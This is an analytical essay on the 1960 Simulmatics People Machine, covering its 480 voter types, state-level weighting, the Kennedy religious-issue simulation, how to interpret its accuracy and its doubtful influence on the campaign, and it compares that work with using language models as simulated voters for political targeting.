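# The 1960 Simulmatics People Machine and political persuasion with voters simulated by language models

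## The 1960 simulation and the question it raises about language models

The Simulmatics Corporation was an American company that used computers to forecast how people would behave. Ed Greenfield, an advertising executive, founded it in 1959, and it went bankrupt in 1970. Its first product, a computer program that Greenfield called the People Machine, sorted American voters into 480 types and estimated how each type would react to the issues of the 1960 presidential campaign. The company turned the results into reports for the Democrats and for John F. Kennedy's campaign.

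Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the idea of simulating voters. A model can answer questions in the role of almost any kind of voter, write a message for that voter and then carry on the conversation. Whether this makes targeted persuasion cheaper and harder to detect depends partly on the software and partly on how voters respond to it.

Greenfield was a lifelong Democrat. On election night in 1952, he watched a computer on CBS correctly forecast that Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, would lose to Dwight Eisenhower. According to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*, he became convinced that Democrats could use such a machine. He recruited social scientists to build one, including Bill McPhee and Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Digital Trends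 also lists the computer scientist Alex Bernstein. Greenfield's pitch offered investors a way of "estimating probable human behavior by the use of computer technology", as quoted in GPB's *If Then*, a 2020 review of a history of the company. Elections were the company's first market, and the historian Jill Lepore, who wrote that history, lists among its other clients a newspaper and an advertising agency (the New York Times and Young & Rubicam, according to Lepore (2020), in *IF THEN*) and the Department of Defense.

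Some Democrats disliked the plan from the start. GPB recounts that Newton Minow, then an adviser to Stevenson, read Greenfield's proposal in 1959 and told a colleague that the machine would never work, that it was immoral and that it "should be declared illegal". The first and last objections are somewhat at odds, since there is little reason to ban a machine that cannot work. Evidence that the machine would not work also does not support the other two objections.

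### Segments, targeting and tailoring

Ruth, an invented voter, lives on a farm in Iowa in 1960, attends a Lutheran church and has a small income. The People Machine would have represented her only as a voter type, "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", together with whatever women of that description had told pollsters.

A group of voters who share traits in this way is called a segment. The 480 voter types were segments, but a campaign can use any traits it likes to define others, such as Catholic trade unionists in Ohio or renters under thirty.

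Targeting means choosing who receives a message. If a campaign posts a leaflet about farm prices to Ruth and nothing to a car worker in Detroit, it is targeting her. Tailoring means writing a different message for each segment or person. If the campaign also sends the car worker a leaflet, but about layoffs, it is tailoring. A campaign can target without tailoring, for example by running one television advertisement only in closely fought states. It can also tailor without targeting, as when a website open to everyone shows each visitor a different argument.

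### Four steps, of which the machine did two

Persuading voters by segment takes four steps:

1. Estimate what each segment thinks now.
2. Predict how each segment will react to something the candidate might say or do.
3. Write the message.
4. Deliver it.

Simulmatics did the first two. It pooled old opinion surveys to estimate the attitudes of each voter type, then used those estimates to forecast what would happen if the campaign took a certain turn. It did not write leaflets or buy airtime. It produced a report, which someone on the campaign staff had to read before deciding what to do.

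Simulmatics's best-known advice concerned Kennedy's Catholicism. The company argued that most of the voters who would desert Kennedy over religion had already done so. More open hostility to Catholics would therefore lose him few votes, and it would win him support from Catholics and others who resented the prejudice. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018) quotes the company's conclusion that it therefore made "no sense to brush the religious issue under the rug".

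Simulmatics weighed losses among some voter types against gains among others, but its advice concerned what Kennedy should say to the whole country. Everyone would hear his stand on religious prejudice, including Ruth, whatever she thought of it. The same was true of the other recommendation that accounts of the company usually mention, a stronger stand on civil rights. The New Republic describes an analysis in which condemning anti-Catholic prejudice would appeal to black and Jewish voters. Their expected response was a reason to give the speech, which went out to everyone. In the terms above, Simulmatics used segments to choose a national position, with very little targeting or tailoring.

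Chris Wylie worked as a data analyst for Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that mined data on more than 80 million Facebook users for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and then exposed the firm's practices. According to The Saturday Evening Post, he contrasted a campaign that delivers its message in the public square with one that whispers in each voter's ear. Simulmatics advised a candidate on what to say in public, while Cambridge Analytica sold private messaging aimed at individual voters. The New Republic notes that nobody is sure how well Cambridge Analytica's efforts worked either.

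### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train the program on an enormous amount of text, much of it from public websites and discussion forums. The program predicts each next piece of this text, and the developers adjust billions of its internal numbers to improve the predictions. A further round of training on smaller sets of examples makes the program follow instructions. To produce a sentence, the program picks a next piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

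Any text that the user supplies, called a prompt, shifts those probabilities. A persona prompt gives the model a set of traits to answer with. For a modern Ruth, it might read: "You are a Protestant woman with a low income who lives in the rural Midwest. A candidate for president wants to end subsidies for corn. Do you approve or disapprove?" The training text includes a good deal by and about people who fit that description, which makes some answers more likely than others. A language model answering such a prompt is a simulated voter.

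Suppose the model gives "disapprove" a probability of 0.7. A researcher who runs the prompt a hundred times will get about seventy disapprovals, and may want to report that 70 percent of the segment disapproves. That conclusion needs justification, because the figure reflects which words tend to follow such a description in text, and the share of actual women who oppose the policy could be quite different. The figure also depends on settings unrelated to voters, such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Changing it can make the same prompt yield a divided segment or a nearly unanimous one. If the researcher has the program always choose the most likely word, all hundred responses will be "disapprove."

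With that caution, a language model can take part in each of the four steps. For the first two, the campaign uses persona prompts to ask the simulated Ruth what she thinks, then shows her a slogan and asks again. For the third, it tells the model to write to Ruth instead of answering as her, and it can do this for every segment on its list. For the fourth, delivery, the campaign still needs an advertising account, a list of telephone numbers or an app, because a model can't reach anybody by itself. But where the channel is a conversation, the model writes the message as it delivers it, and can reply to an objection when Ruth raises one.

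Conversation also makes the earlier steps less important, because a campaign that can ask Ruth what worries her has less need to guess it from her religion and income. The method that Simulmatics pioneered might therefore turn out to be the least useful part of the modern version. Simply comparing the old and new simulations would not reveal this possibility.

### The comparison with the People Machine

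Researchers have already drawn the parallel with 1960. Simmons and Hare (2023) open their review, *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, with the People Machine and the 1961 *Harper's* article by Thomas B. Morgan that made it famous. Morgan quoted the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who called the effort "the A-bomb of the social sciences". Simmons and Hare find the fears in that article enduring and worth revisiting now that new technology might be used to measure, study and persuade public opinion.

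The review has a narrower subject. It defines a subpopulation representative model as one that approximates certain characteristics of a human group "to some useful degree", and it lists thirteen systems or proposals that use language models this way. Most of the groups are American. The most common task is extracting opinions, and a few systems predict votes or try to reproduce psychology experiments. The proposed uses include targeted marketing and direct contact, in which the model converses with the population it represents. In 2023, researchers were mainly working on the steps that Simulmatics had worked on, while writing and delivering messages were more distant prospects.

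Simmons and Hare call it obvious in hindsight that the technology of 1960 was "woefully underpowered" for the complexities of voter behavior. They don't argue for this claim in their introduction, but they do describe the sparse cell problem, which any model built on segments must face. Each extra trait divides the survey respondents into smaller groups, until many groups hold too few people to support an estimate. In the 1960 simulation, some 100,000 interviews spread over 480 voter types averaged about 208 per type, or roughly four per type in each of fifty states.

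Lepore, as quoted by GPB, gives three reasons for the company's failure: "Data was scarce. Models were weak. Computers were slow." These correspond closely to the three foundations of the new technique listed in *Election Simulation* (1965), an academic article of the time: survey archives and election statistics, social science theory, and the electronic computer. Computing speed is no longer an obstacle. Language models have abundant data, but it consists of what people chose to write online, whereas Simulmatics had answers from pollsters' interviews. It is doubtful that language models improve on the theory. Pool and his colleagues had to write down their assumptions about how a Protestant Democrat would respond to a Catholic candidate, so a critic could read and dispute them. A language model's equivalent assumptions are spread across billions of numbers, so a critic can't read them in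 the same way.

A language model will also answer questions on which nobody has any data. Simmons and Hare use "model sensitivity" to mean how much a task relies on the model's extrapolation instead of observed data, and they illustrate it with work by Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee on American surveys. The easiest task is to fill in the answer of a respondent who skipped a question that other people answered. It is harder to estimate opinion in a year when pollsters left the question out, using answers from other years. The hardest task is to predict answers to a question for which the model has no observed answers. A campaign that wants Ruth's reaction to a slogan written this morning faces this hardest task, which matters most for persuasion. Good results on the easier tasks are weak evidence of how well a model will do on it.

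### Four claims and the evidence that bears on them

The worry about language models in politics combines the claims that simulated voters are accurate, that tailored messages are more persuasive, that language models make these methods cheaper, and that they make them harder to detect. None of these claims implies another. For example, simulated voters could be accurate even if tailored messages worked no better than ordinary ones. A technique that doesn't work could also be cheap, and campaigns might buy it anyway.

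Historians can establish from archived letters, contracts and reports what Simulmatics promised, what it delivered and who read its work. They can't tell how many votes that work moved, because the election happened once, with no comparison group of voters who heard from a Kennedy given different advice. Even a perfect match between the advice and Kennedy's conduct would prove little about the company's influence if the campaign's own advisers were recommending the same thing.

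Researchers test the accuracy of these simulations by comparing simulated voters' answers with real surveys or votes. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) compares three versions of a simulation with the 2020 and 2024 presidential results in 22 states. *ElectionSim* (2024) addresses the related problem of making simulated electorates large and varied enough to resemble a country. A model whose training text includes news from after an election may have learned the result, so the informative test is an out-of-sample one, on outcomes that did not exist when the prediction was made. If the persona prompt includes the voter's party, it already contains most of the answer, because most Democrats vote for Democrats. Even an accurate forecast of how Ruth will vote does not show whether any message would change her mind.

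Researchers need randomized experiments to measure how much a message changes opinions. They show the message to a randomly chosen group, then compare that group's opinions with those of people who did not see it. The difference is the treatment effect. To measure the benefit of tailoring, they need to compare tailored messages with the best single message sent to everyone. If the single message moves opinion by 4 points and tailored versions move it by 5, tailoring adds only 1 point, although the tailored versions have a 5-point effect compared with no message. These experiments can measure the gain from tailoring fairly well for the people, issue and model studied. They are a less certain guide to a real campaign, where people can ignore the message and opponents can respond.

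Cost estimates require less theory, but it is easy to count the wrong cost. A language model can cut the cost of drafting a leaflet to almost nothing, but the campaign's total spending hardly changes if most of it goes to postage or advertising space. The useful figure is the cost per voter persuaded, and calculating it requires the treatment effect from the experiments.

Detection is the hardest of the four to study, because successful hiding leaves little to observe. When Kennedy spoke about religion in 1960, Republicans and reporters could hear the speech without any rule requiring its disclosure. Researchers today can search ad libraries, which are online platforms' public archives of political advertisements, and can read campaigns' spending reports and the rules on labelling. These sources can provide good evidence of use, but a lack of evidence is ambiguous, because an archived advertisement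 may not reveal that a model wrote it or that simulated voters helped choose it, and a private conversation between Ruth and a chatbot may never reach an archive.

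## How the People Machine worked and how well it predicted 1960

Simulmatics forecast how voters would react to a campaign that had barely begun, using old opinion polls, an estimate of who lived in each state, and rules its researchers wrote about how party and religion would influence votes. The simulated results correlated .82 with the actual vote for Kennedy. That was impressive for a first attempt, but it is weaker evidence for the 480 voter types than it looks.

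### From old interviews to a table of opinions

The People Machine used data from some fifty national surveys conducted between 1952 and 1958, according to Janda's *Computer applications in political science*, a review for a 1967 computer conference. The Saturday Evening Post gives the number of interviews as more than 100,000, while *Summer Rerun*, a 2018 post on the blog Chicago Boyz, gives 130,000. These totals work out to an average of between 2,000 and 2,600 people per survey.

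Seven variables defined the voter types. Descriptions of individual types mention region, community size, race, religion, class and sex. The seventh was probably party, since the religious simulation needed it. People with the same combination went into the same type, regardless of which survey they had answered or when.

The researchers also had to sort the questions, because pollsters rarely ask the same thing in the same words. One pollster might ask whether the country spends too much on foreign aid, and another whether foreign aid does any good. Lepore reports in an essay on History News Network that the researchers grouped the issues into 52 clusters. Treating two such questions as one gives more answers per cluster but obscures a difference that may matter to some voters.

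The full table has a row for each of the 480 types and a column for each of the 52 clusters of issues, or 24,960 cells in all. Ruth's row would hold her type's answers on farm policy, foreign aid, civil rights and other issues.

Pooling interviews from several years makes sense only if opinions stay fairly stable or change in a regular way. *Election Simulation* reports that response levels did vary over time, but that tests gave "some suggestion of linearity across voter-types". Suppose support for foreign aid fell by ten points in every type between 1952 and 1958. The pooled figures would be wrong about the level in 1960, but right about which types were more supportive than others and by how much. That may be enough for comparing states. Pooling does more damage if only one type changed its mind, because the average of its old and new answers would match neither its earlier opinion nor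 its current one.

### Building a state out of voter types

A national survey of 2,000 people includes an average of about forty per state, and fewer in small states, which is too few to show who is ahead. States cast the electoral votes that choose a president, so Simulmatics needed an estimate for each state. To get these, it built synthetic states from the voter types.

The calculation is a weighted average. Write v(t) for the share of type t that supports Kennedy, and w(s,t) for the share of state s's voters who belong to type t. Kennedy's simulated share in the state is then

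V(s) = w(s,1) × v(1) + w(s,2) × v(2) + … + w(s,480) × v(480).

If 70 percent of a state's voters belonged to a type that gave Kennedy 40 percent of its vote, and the other 30 percent to a type that gave him 80 percent, his share there would be 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52 percent. Statisticians now use the term post-stratification for weighting each type's estimate by that type's share of the population.

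The method lets a forecaster make estimates for a state where pollsters interviewed hardly anyone, by using people of the same type elsewhere in place of the missing respondents. It assumes that they are good stand-ins. In the simulation, two states in the same region differ only in their mix of voter types, so it misses any political character particular to one state. For example, it assumes that a low-income Protestant woman on an Iowa farm votes exactly like her counterpart on an Ohio farm, regardless of what the local party organization, newspaper or governor has been doing.

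Political scientists still use a refined version of the procedure, called multilevel regression with post-stratification, and count the Simulmatics work among its forerunners. The modern form, which dates from 2004, adds a statistical model that estimates each small segment partly from similar segments.

### The religious-issue simulation

The data described opinion in the 1950s. To predict how voters would react to something new, the researchers added a theory about cross-pressure, which a voter feels when two loyalties conflict. The theory holds that these voters are more likely to change sides than voters whose loyalties agree. The idea suited the company's staff because McPhee had co-written *Voting* (1954), a well-known study of how people decide whom to vote for.

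*Religion and Politics* (Converse, 1961), a paper based on University of Michigan surveys, begins with the extreme case of a Catholic woman in a border state who came from an otherwise Baptist family and held local office in the Republican Party. She could not vote for a Democrat, and told the interviewer that it looked as if she would have to "go against my church". A Protestant Democrat had the opposite difficulty.

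Protestant Democrats mattered more to Kennedy because his party started with an advantage it could lose. *Election Simulation* gives party identification in 1960 as 45 percent Democratic, 31 percent Republican and 24 percent independent. If all three groups had voted at the same rate and each party had kept its supporters, Kennedy would have needed only a little over a fifth of the independents. The danger was that Democrats would vote Republican, and Converse found that more than a quarter of them had done so for Eisenhower in both 1952 and 1956.

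Late in the summer of 1960, the researchers simulated what would happen if Kennedy confronted the religious issue directly. Janda writes that the computer applied one of several sets of calculations to each voter type, based on assumptions about how the issue would affect party identifiers and religious groups. A simplified example shows how such rules work, though its numbers are invented and it does not reproduce the company's equations.

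Let d be the share of a voter type that would vote Democratic if nobody mentioned religion, and k the share that would vote for Kennedy if everybody were talking about it.

- For Protestant Democrats, k = d × (1 − a), where a is the fraction of Kennedy's supporters whom the issue drives away.
- For Catholics of either party, k = d + (1 − d) × c, where c is the fraction of his opponents whom it wins over.
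- For Protestant Republicans, whose loyalties agree, k = d.

Say that Ruth is a Democrat, that 80 percent of her type would normally vote Democratic, and that the issue drives away a quarter of those. Kennedy's share of the type falls to 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent. For Catholic Republicans, say that he starts with 10 percent and wins over 30 percent of the rest. He ends with 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37 percent. Two imaginary states then need only their mix of types:

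| Voter type | Kennedy's share, religion quiet | Kennedy's share, religion prominent | Share of State A | Share of State B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Democrats | 80% | 60% | 45% | 25% |
| Protestant Republicans | 10% | 10% | 45% | 25% |
| Catholic Democrats | 80% | 86% | 5% | 30% |
| Catholic Republicans | 10% | 37% | 5% | 20% |

In State A, which is 90 percent Protestant, Kennedy was already losing with 45 percent and drops to about 38. In State B, where half the voters are Catholic, he rises from 48.5 percent to 50.7 and wins the state. An issue that loses a candidate votes can still help him if he loses them in states he would have lost anyway and gains votes where the race is close.

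The result depends heavily on a and c. If the issue wins over 20 percent of Kennedy's Catholic opponents instead of 30, he gets 48.3 percent in State B and loses it. More interviews about past votes would not settle which value is right, because a and c describe how voters would react to events that have not happened. Simulmatics's researchers had to assume such reactions because nobody had measured them in a randomized experiment.

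The starting point, d, also depends on the choice of base year. *Election Simulation* points out that the equation for Protestant Republicans used 1956. Eisenhower won that year in a landslide, so the equation builds in an attraction to Nixon. A base year with a less popular Republican would have given Kennedy a little more support among the same voter types.

The company's actual output followed the same pattern as the example. Chicago Boyz reports that, in the simulation, confronting the religious issue directly moved eleven states with 122 electoral votes away from Kennedy and brought him six states with 132. This seems to conflict with the company's argument that he had already "lost the bulk of the votes he would lose". Both could be true if the count compares an election about religion with one in which religion played no part. In that case, most of the losses in the eleven states would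 have occurred by August, while most of the gains would have been still to come.

Kennedy's net gain was 10 of the 537 electoral votes at stake. The six states he gained averaged 22 votes each, so if one state of average size had not switched, he would have had a net loss of 12. The net figure therefore depended on predicting several close states correctly, which is harder than predicting the general pattern. The argument that the damage was already done did not rely on that figure.

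### What a correlation of .82 means

Janda reports a correlation of .82 between the simulation and the actual vote for Kennedy. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Squaring .82 gives about .67, so a straight-line prediction from the simulated results would account for roughly two thirds of the variation in the real ones.

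Forecasts can correlate highly with the results without being close to them. If a model gives Kennedy 41, 45, 49, 53 and 57 percent in five states, and he receives 49, 53, 57, 61 and 65, the correlation is a perfect 1. But every forecast is 8 points too low, and the model predicts the wrong winner in two of the five states.

*Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015) misreports Janda's figure as a success rate, stating that Pool and his colleagues predicted the outcome of the 1960 and 1964 elections "with 82% accuracy". Janda's figure is not a percentage, and it applies only to 1960. His review does include a success rate for a different simulation, Michael Shapiro and Cleo Cherryholmes's model of roll-call votes in the House of Representatives, which correctly predicted members' votes in 85 percent of cases. The same model's estimates of how the House would divide on each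 bill correlated above .95 with the actual divisions, but neither number can be calculated from the other.

Judging how far off the People Machine usually was requires its root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss across states. Misses of 1, 1, 1 and 9 points average 3, but their root-mean-square error is about 4.6 because squaring gives the large miss more weight. Janda reports the correlation but not this error, and does not say how many states the correlation covers.

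*Election Simulation* cites a February 1965 letter in which Pool told its author that weighting each state by its electoral vote would not substantially change the correlations or the root-mean-square error. Good results in many small states were therefore not offsetting bad ones in the large states that decide elections. One figure the article takes from the company's book covers only "32 Northern states". Leaving out the South would be reasonable, since Southern Protestants had long voted Democratic for their own reasons, but the resulting statistic is not national.

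### What was fixed before the vote

The 1960 forecast has a good claim to be an out-of-sample test, because both the surveys and the rules predate the result. The surveys ended in 1958, and Janda dates the simulation to late summer, months before the vote. According to Chicago Boyz, Robert Kennedy had the report less than three weeks before his brother's September 12 speech on religion to a group of ministers in Houston, though it would take archival research to establish whether the report influenced the speech. *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* remarks that modern simulations of how opinions spread are rarely compared with actual votes.

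The simulation estimated what would happen if religion became an open and bitter issue, and it is debatable whether it did. Converse describes a remarkable consensus among the candidates and most party and church leaders in trying to stifle the subject. Voters still divided sharply by religion, so the election could count as the simulated scenario or as a milder one.

A team that simulates several scenarios can wait for the election result and then report the scenario that came closest. The best of five scenarios will tend to have a higher correlation with the result than one chosen in advance, even if none of the five has any special merit. The company did devise the religious scenario before the election, since it included it in an August report to its client. Still, the scenario's accuracy would be easier to judge with the correlations for everything the company simulated that summer.

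The 1964 rerun is a different kind of evidence. *Candidates, issues, and strategies* (Pool, 1964) covered only the 1960 election. The revised edition (Pool, Abelson and Popkin, 1965) added the contest between Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater. Janda calls the 1964 model essentially the same, but says that the researchers adjusted the equations and parameters for the new situation. They had little choice, because neither candidate was Catholic and the rules about Catholicism did not apply.

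Janda thinks that this exercise, more than the 1960 forecast, showed what simulation was good for. A computer program can't be written from vague ideas, so the researchers had to turn their notions about the campaign into definite statements about cause and effect, which they could then compare and improve. That is a sound reason to build a model, but it doesn't show that the 1960 rules could forecast another election, because the researchers replaced them. Janda gives no accuracy figure for 1964, so anyone judging whether the People Machine could be relied on for the next campaign would have evidence from only one election.

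### How the assumed reactions compare with what voters did

Converse's surveys, conducted outside the company, allow a check on the cross-pressure rules. The Michigan researchers interviewed 1,929 adults before the 1956 election and went back to the same people in 1958 and twice in 1960, reaching 1,217 of them before the vote and 1,169 after it. This let them see who had changed sides without relying on people's memories, which had proved unreliable.

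Converse compared the 1960 vote with a "normal vote", an estimate of how a group would divide if no short-term influence favored either party.

| Group | Democratic share, 1956 | Normal Democratic share | Kennedy's share, 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | about 50% | 62–64% | 81% |
| Protestants | 36% | a little under 50% | 37% |

Converse argues that Kennedy's candidacy gained him 17 to 19 points among Catholics and lost him somewhat over 10 among Protestants. The first and last columns show a 30-point gain among Catholics and no loss among Protestants because they also include the effect of Eisenhower's departure. Eisenhower had drawn Democrats of both religions away from their party at about the same rate, so both groups should have drifted back once he was no longer running. Instead, Catholics rose well above their normal level of Democratic support, and Protestants stayed below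 theirs.

The Simulmatics researchers thus correctly expected the directions of the effects and that they would be large on both sides. This supports the general theory more than it supports any particular number in their equations. Converse's estimates are also not experimental. They depend on the normal vote, which nobody observed, though the pattern by church attendance is hard to explain any other way.

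A simpler forecast could have used just two voter types, Catholics and Protestants, instead of the People Machine's 480. In a state where 40 percent of voters are Catholic and the rest Protestant, Converse's national rates imply a Democratic share of about 42 percent in 1956 and 55 percent in 1960, a rise of 13 points. In a state with 5 percent Catholics, they imply about 37 percent and 39 percent, a rise of 2 or 3 points. Nobody had the 1960 rates in August, but anyone could have guessed that Kennedy would do better than Stevenson had where there were many Catholics.

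A hand calculation using each state's 1956 result and an allowance for its Catholic population might therefore have produced a fairly high correlation too. Janda doesn't compare the .82 with such a baseline or with results from ordinary polls, so we can't tell from that figure whether the People Machine's 480 voter types added a lot or very little.

Converse also found that about 30 percent of Protestant Democrats defected in both 1956 and 1960, but they were largely different people, so a simulation could get the total right and still be wrong about who defected. In 1956, church attendance had made little difference, with defection rates of between 25 and 31 percent at the extremes. In 1960, outside the South, 36 percent of those who attended regularly voted Republican, against 11 percent of those who seldom went and 6 percent of those who never did (only 18 people in the sample).

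A model that repeated the 1956 defection rate would have matched the national figure for 1960 almost exactly, but it would have been wrong about who was defecting and why. Those errors cancel out in a forecast of the total. A campaign that used the model to choose which Protestant Democrats to visit would have wasted much of its effort on people who had no objection to Kennedy.

Descriptions of the voter types do not list church attendance among the traits. If it was not one of the seven, Ruth, who went to a Lutheran church, belonged to the same type as an otherwise similar neighbor who never went to church, and the simulation would have given the two women the same chance of deserting Kennedy. Going by Converse's figures, a regular churchgoer was about six times as likely to desert him as someone who never went.

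### Too few interviews in each cell

Adding church attendance to the list would address this but make the sparse cell problem worse. With four levels of attendance, the 480 types would become 1,920, and 100,000 interviews would average only 52 people per type.

The data in the table were already sparse. The average of about 208 interviews per type assumes that every survey asked the relevant question. A question asked in only ten of the fifty surveys would have about 20,000 answers, or 42 per type, and one asked in a single survey would have about four per type. If opinion in a type is evenly divided, and the respondents are a random sample of it, the usual margin of error is 7 percentage points either way with 208 interviews, 15 with 42, and nearly 50 with four, which is too wide for the cell to be of any use. These are averages, and types vary in size. The surveys surely included many more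 white Protestant housewives than, say, black Catholic professionals in small Western towns.

Lepore's account, reprinted by Bunk, describes a simulation that could test scenarios on "an endlessly customizable virtual population". The computer would have returned a number for any voter type and any issue, but many of those numbers would have been based on a handful of people interviewed years earlier.

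Small samples for individual voter types do much less harm to forecasts for whole states. If a state consists of forty equally common types with 42 interviews each, the random errors partly cancel, and the margin of error falls from 15 points for a single type to between 2 and 3 for the state. The simulation could therefore achieve a respectable state-level correlation even if its estimates for most individual types, such as Ruth's, were poor.

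Errors in the assumed reactions do not cancel in this way. If the researchers overestimated how many Protestants would desert Kennedy, the error affected every type of Protestant Democrat in every state where those voters lived. More interviews about past votes would not have corrected it.

*Election Simulation* suggests tree analysis, which James Morgan and John Sonquist had proposed in 1963, as one way to use scarce interviews better. The analyst splits the respondents by whichever trait best separates their answers, then keeps splitting each group until the groups become too small. Because the types are not fixed in advance, they would differ from one issue to the next, and a campaign could no longer use a single set of 480 for everything. On the religious question, the method might have separated churchgoers from others early on and never split them by town size. To find that split, the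 analyst would have needed answers from people who had already been asked about a Catholic candidate.

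## What the archives show about its influence, and what came after

Simulmatics' best-known recommendations were that Kennedy speak openly about his religion and take a stronger stand on civil rights, and he did both. But the surviving records give little reason to think the company caused either decision. Other people were giving him similar advice, and he had already followed it on religion in the spring of 1960, months before Simulmatics reported on the subject.

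### The advice of 1960 and who else gave it

Greenfield and Pool had promised much more exact advice than a general recommendation. Their 1959 proposal, Project Macroscope, used the example of a strong civil rights speech in the Deep South. The model would predict the speech's effect on each of 1,000 groups of voters and add up the results by state. According to The New Yorker's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future* (2020), they might then tell a candidate that the speech would lose him 2 or 3 percent of the vote in several Southern states he would carry anyway, but could gain him half a percent in a crucial Northern state.

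Simulmatics' first client was the Democratic Advisory Council, a group within the Democratic National Committee that favored Stevenson. It paid the equivalent of nearly $600,000 in 2020 dollars for a study of Black voters. The company's pooled surveys included 6,564 Black respondents, 4,050 of them in the North. Studying them as a distinct group was an advance. George Gallup, the best-known pollster of the period, had left Black Americans out of his surveys, partly because he depended on Southern newspapers that did not want to print Black people's opinions.

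The sample was still too small for what Greenfield and Pool had promised. If a tenth of a Northern state's voters are Black, a candidate must persuade 5 percent of them to gain half a percent of the state's vote. If only a tenth of the pooled interviews included the relevant question, about 405 Black respondents in the North answered it. The usual margin of error for their current opinion would be about 5 percentage points, as large as the shift the candidate needs. The researchers would also have had to guess how a speech that nobody had given would change that opinion.

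Kennedy's own pollster, Louis Harris, advised him to address the religious issue about four months before Simulmatics did. Altschuler (1995), in *The First Modern Presidential Campaign*, compares the memoirs and journalism about Harris with his original reports. In the spring of 1960, Kennedy faced Hubert Humphrey in the Democratic primary in West Virginia, an overwhelmingly Protestant state. Three weeks before the vote, polls showed Humphrey surging ahead. Harris told Kennedy that he would lose unless he addressed the religious issue directly. Kennedy's father, his brother Robert and most of his Washington advisers disagreed, but Kennedy took Harris's advice. He attacked religious bigotry in his speeches and appeared in a half-hour television program in which Franklin Roosevelt Jr. asked him about the influence of the Catholic Church. He won with 61 percent of the vote.

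Harris recalled in 1989 that when he went back to voters after the broadcast, many intended to vote for Kennedy to show that West Virginians were not bigots. This closely resembles the reaction against prejudice that Simulmatics predicted in August. If Harris remembered correctly, he heard about it from actual voters, whereas the Simulmatics researchers had to assume it.

Simulmatics also argued that most of the voters who would desert Kennedy had already done so. Harris had made a similar argument in June 1958, and it had not held up. He reported that Kennedy was losing 7 percent of the vote in West Virginia because of his religion, that more than half of those voters were Republicans who would probably choose Nixon anyway, and that Kennedy had no reason to raise the subject. But 62 percent of the people Harris polled were unfamiliar with Kennedy. Many of them later learned that he was Catholic,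 and his comfortable January 1960 lead over Humphrey was gone by April. The argument was safer in August, when far more voters knew Kennedy's religion.

Kennedy's staff had been thinking about Catholic votes for years. Newman (1987), in *A Guide to the Microfilm Edition of Presidential Campaigns*, catalogs a large selection of the campaign's files. They include an unsigned 1956 memorandum, "The Catholic Vote in 1952 and 1956", in which Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen argued that the Democrats would be unwise to ignore Catholics. It circulated as the work of John Bailey, a Connecticut Democrat, to deflect criticism.

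The campaign also hired James Wine from the National Council of Churches to run Community Relations, an office on the religious issue that answered up to a thousand letters a week. McWilliams (2017) describes the office as the campaign's response to mounting religious opposition.

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Sorensen | Argues that Democrats need Catholic votes |
| Spring 1960 | Simulmatics, for the Democratic Advisory Council | Studies Black voters and favors a stronger stand on civil rights |
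| April 1960 | Harris | Urges Kennedy to confront the religious issue in West Virginia |
| April and May 1960 | Kennedy | Attacks bigotry in speeches and answers questions about his church on television |
| August 1960 | Simulmatics, for the Kennedy campaign | Advises against avoiding the religious issue |
| September 12, 1960 | Kennedy | Speaks about his religion to ministers in Houston |
| October 1960 | John and Robert Kennedy | Intervene after a judge sentences Martin Luther King Jr. to hard labor |

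The claim that Simulmatics influenced the campaign on civil rights is harder to check because "a stronger stand" could mean many things. The campaign's best-known act on civil rights came after King was sentenced to four months at hard labor, when Kennedy telephoned King's wife, Coretta Scott King, and Robert Kennedy telephoned the judge. In an introduction to Newman's guide, the historian Richard Fried writes that the calls had a dramatic effect in the Black community.

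Simulmatics could not have recommended those calls in the spring or summer, because nobody knew then that King would be in prison. At most, its study made Kennedy more willing to act when the chance came, and he had other reasons to be willing. Eisenhower had won many Black votes in 1956, and the sit-ins that began in Greensboro, North Carolina, in February 1960 had put segregation in the news. Kennedy also had an adviser on the subject, Marjorie McKenzie Lawson, who had been writing to him since at least December 1958.

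### Testing the claim that the advice mattered

If Kennedy would probably have made a decision anyway, its agreement with Simulmatics's advice is weak evidence of influence. Suppose he had a 90 percent chance of giving the Houston speech if he ignored the August report, and was certain to give it if the report persuaded him. The speech is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the report persuaded him (1 ÷ 0.9), so it is very weak evidence that the report did. If the chance without the report had been 10 percent, the speech would be ten times as likely and would be good evidence. The 90 percent figure is more realistic, because Kennedy had already confronted the issue of his Catholicism in West Virginia and won.

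The evidence for Harris's influence in West Virginia is much better. He recommended a step that most of Kennedy's circle opposed, and Kennedy took it. This influence did not depend on great accuracy. In the Wisconsin primary, Harris's last surveys overestimated Kennedy's share in eight of the ten congressional districts. According to Sorensen, Kennedy felt that Harris's desire to please his client sometimes unintentionally colored his analyses.

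Kennedy is not known to have followed Simulmatics' advice against the wishes of his other advisers. According to The New Republic, Lepore found that many of its recommendations largely repeated "fairly commonplace political wisdom among his close circle of advisers".

Kennedy's private polls offer a more general explanation for his positions. Jacobs and Shapiro (1994), in *Issues, Candidate Image, and Priming*, find that his policy positions were related to the results of these polls. Using archives and interviews, they argue that he deliberately emphasized popular issues to influence how voters judged him as a person. The statistical relationship alone does not establish that the polls shaped his positions, since a politician and the public can reach the same view separately, but Jacobs and Shapiro also present evidence of what the campaign intended.

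Newman's catalog lists dozens of Harris polls from 1957 to 1960, many of them covering the religious issue. The reports divided voters by region, income and other traits, and recommended the policy positions most likely to win votes. Kennedy's staff therefore already had advice based on voter segments, drawn from much newer interviews than Simulmatics had. The catalog's index has no entry for Simulmatics, but this is only slight evidence that the company was unimportant, because the catalog covers selected files and leaves out Robert Kennedy's papers, where a report sent to him would more likely be.

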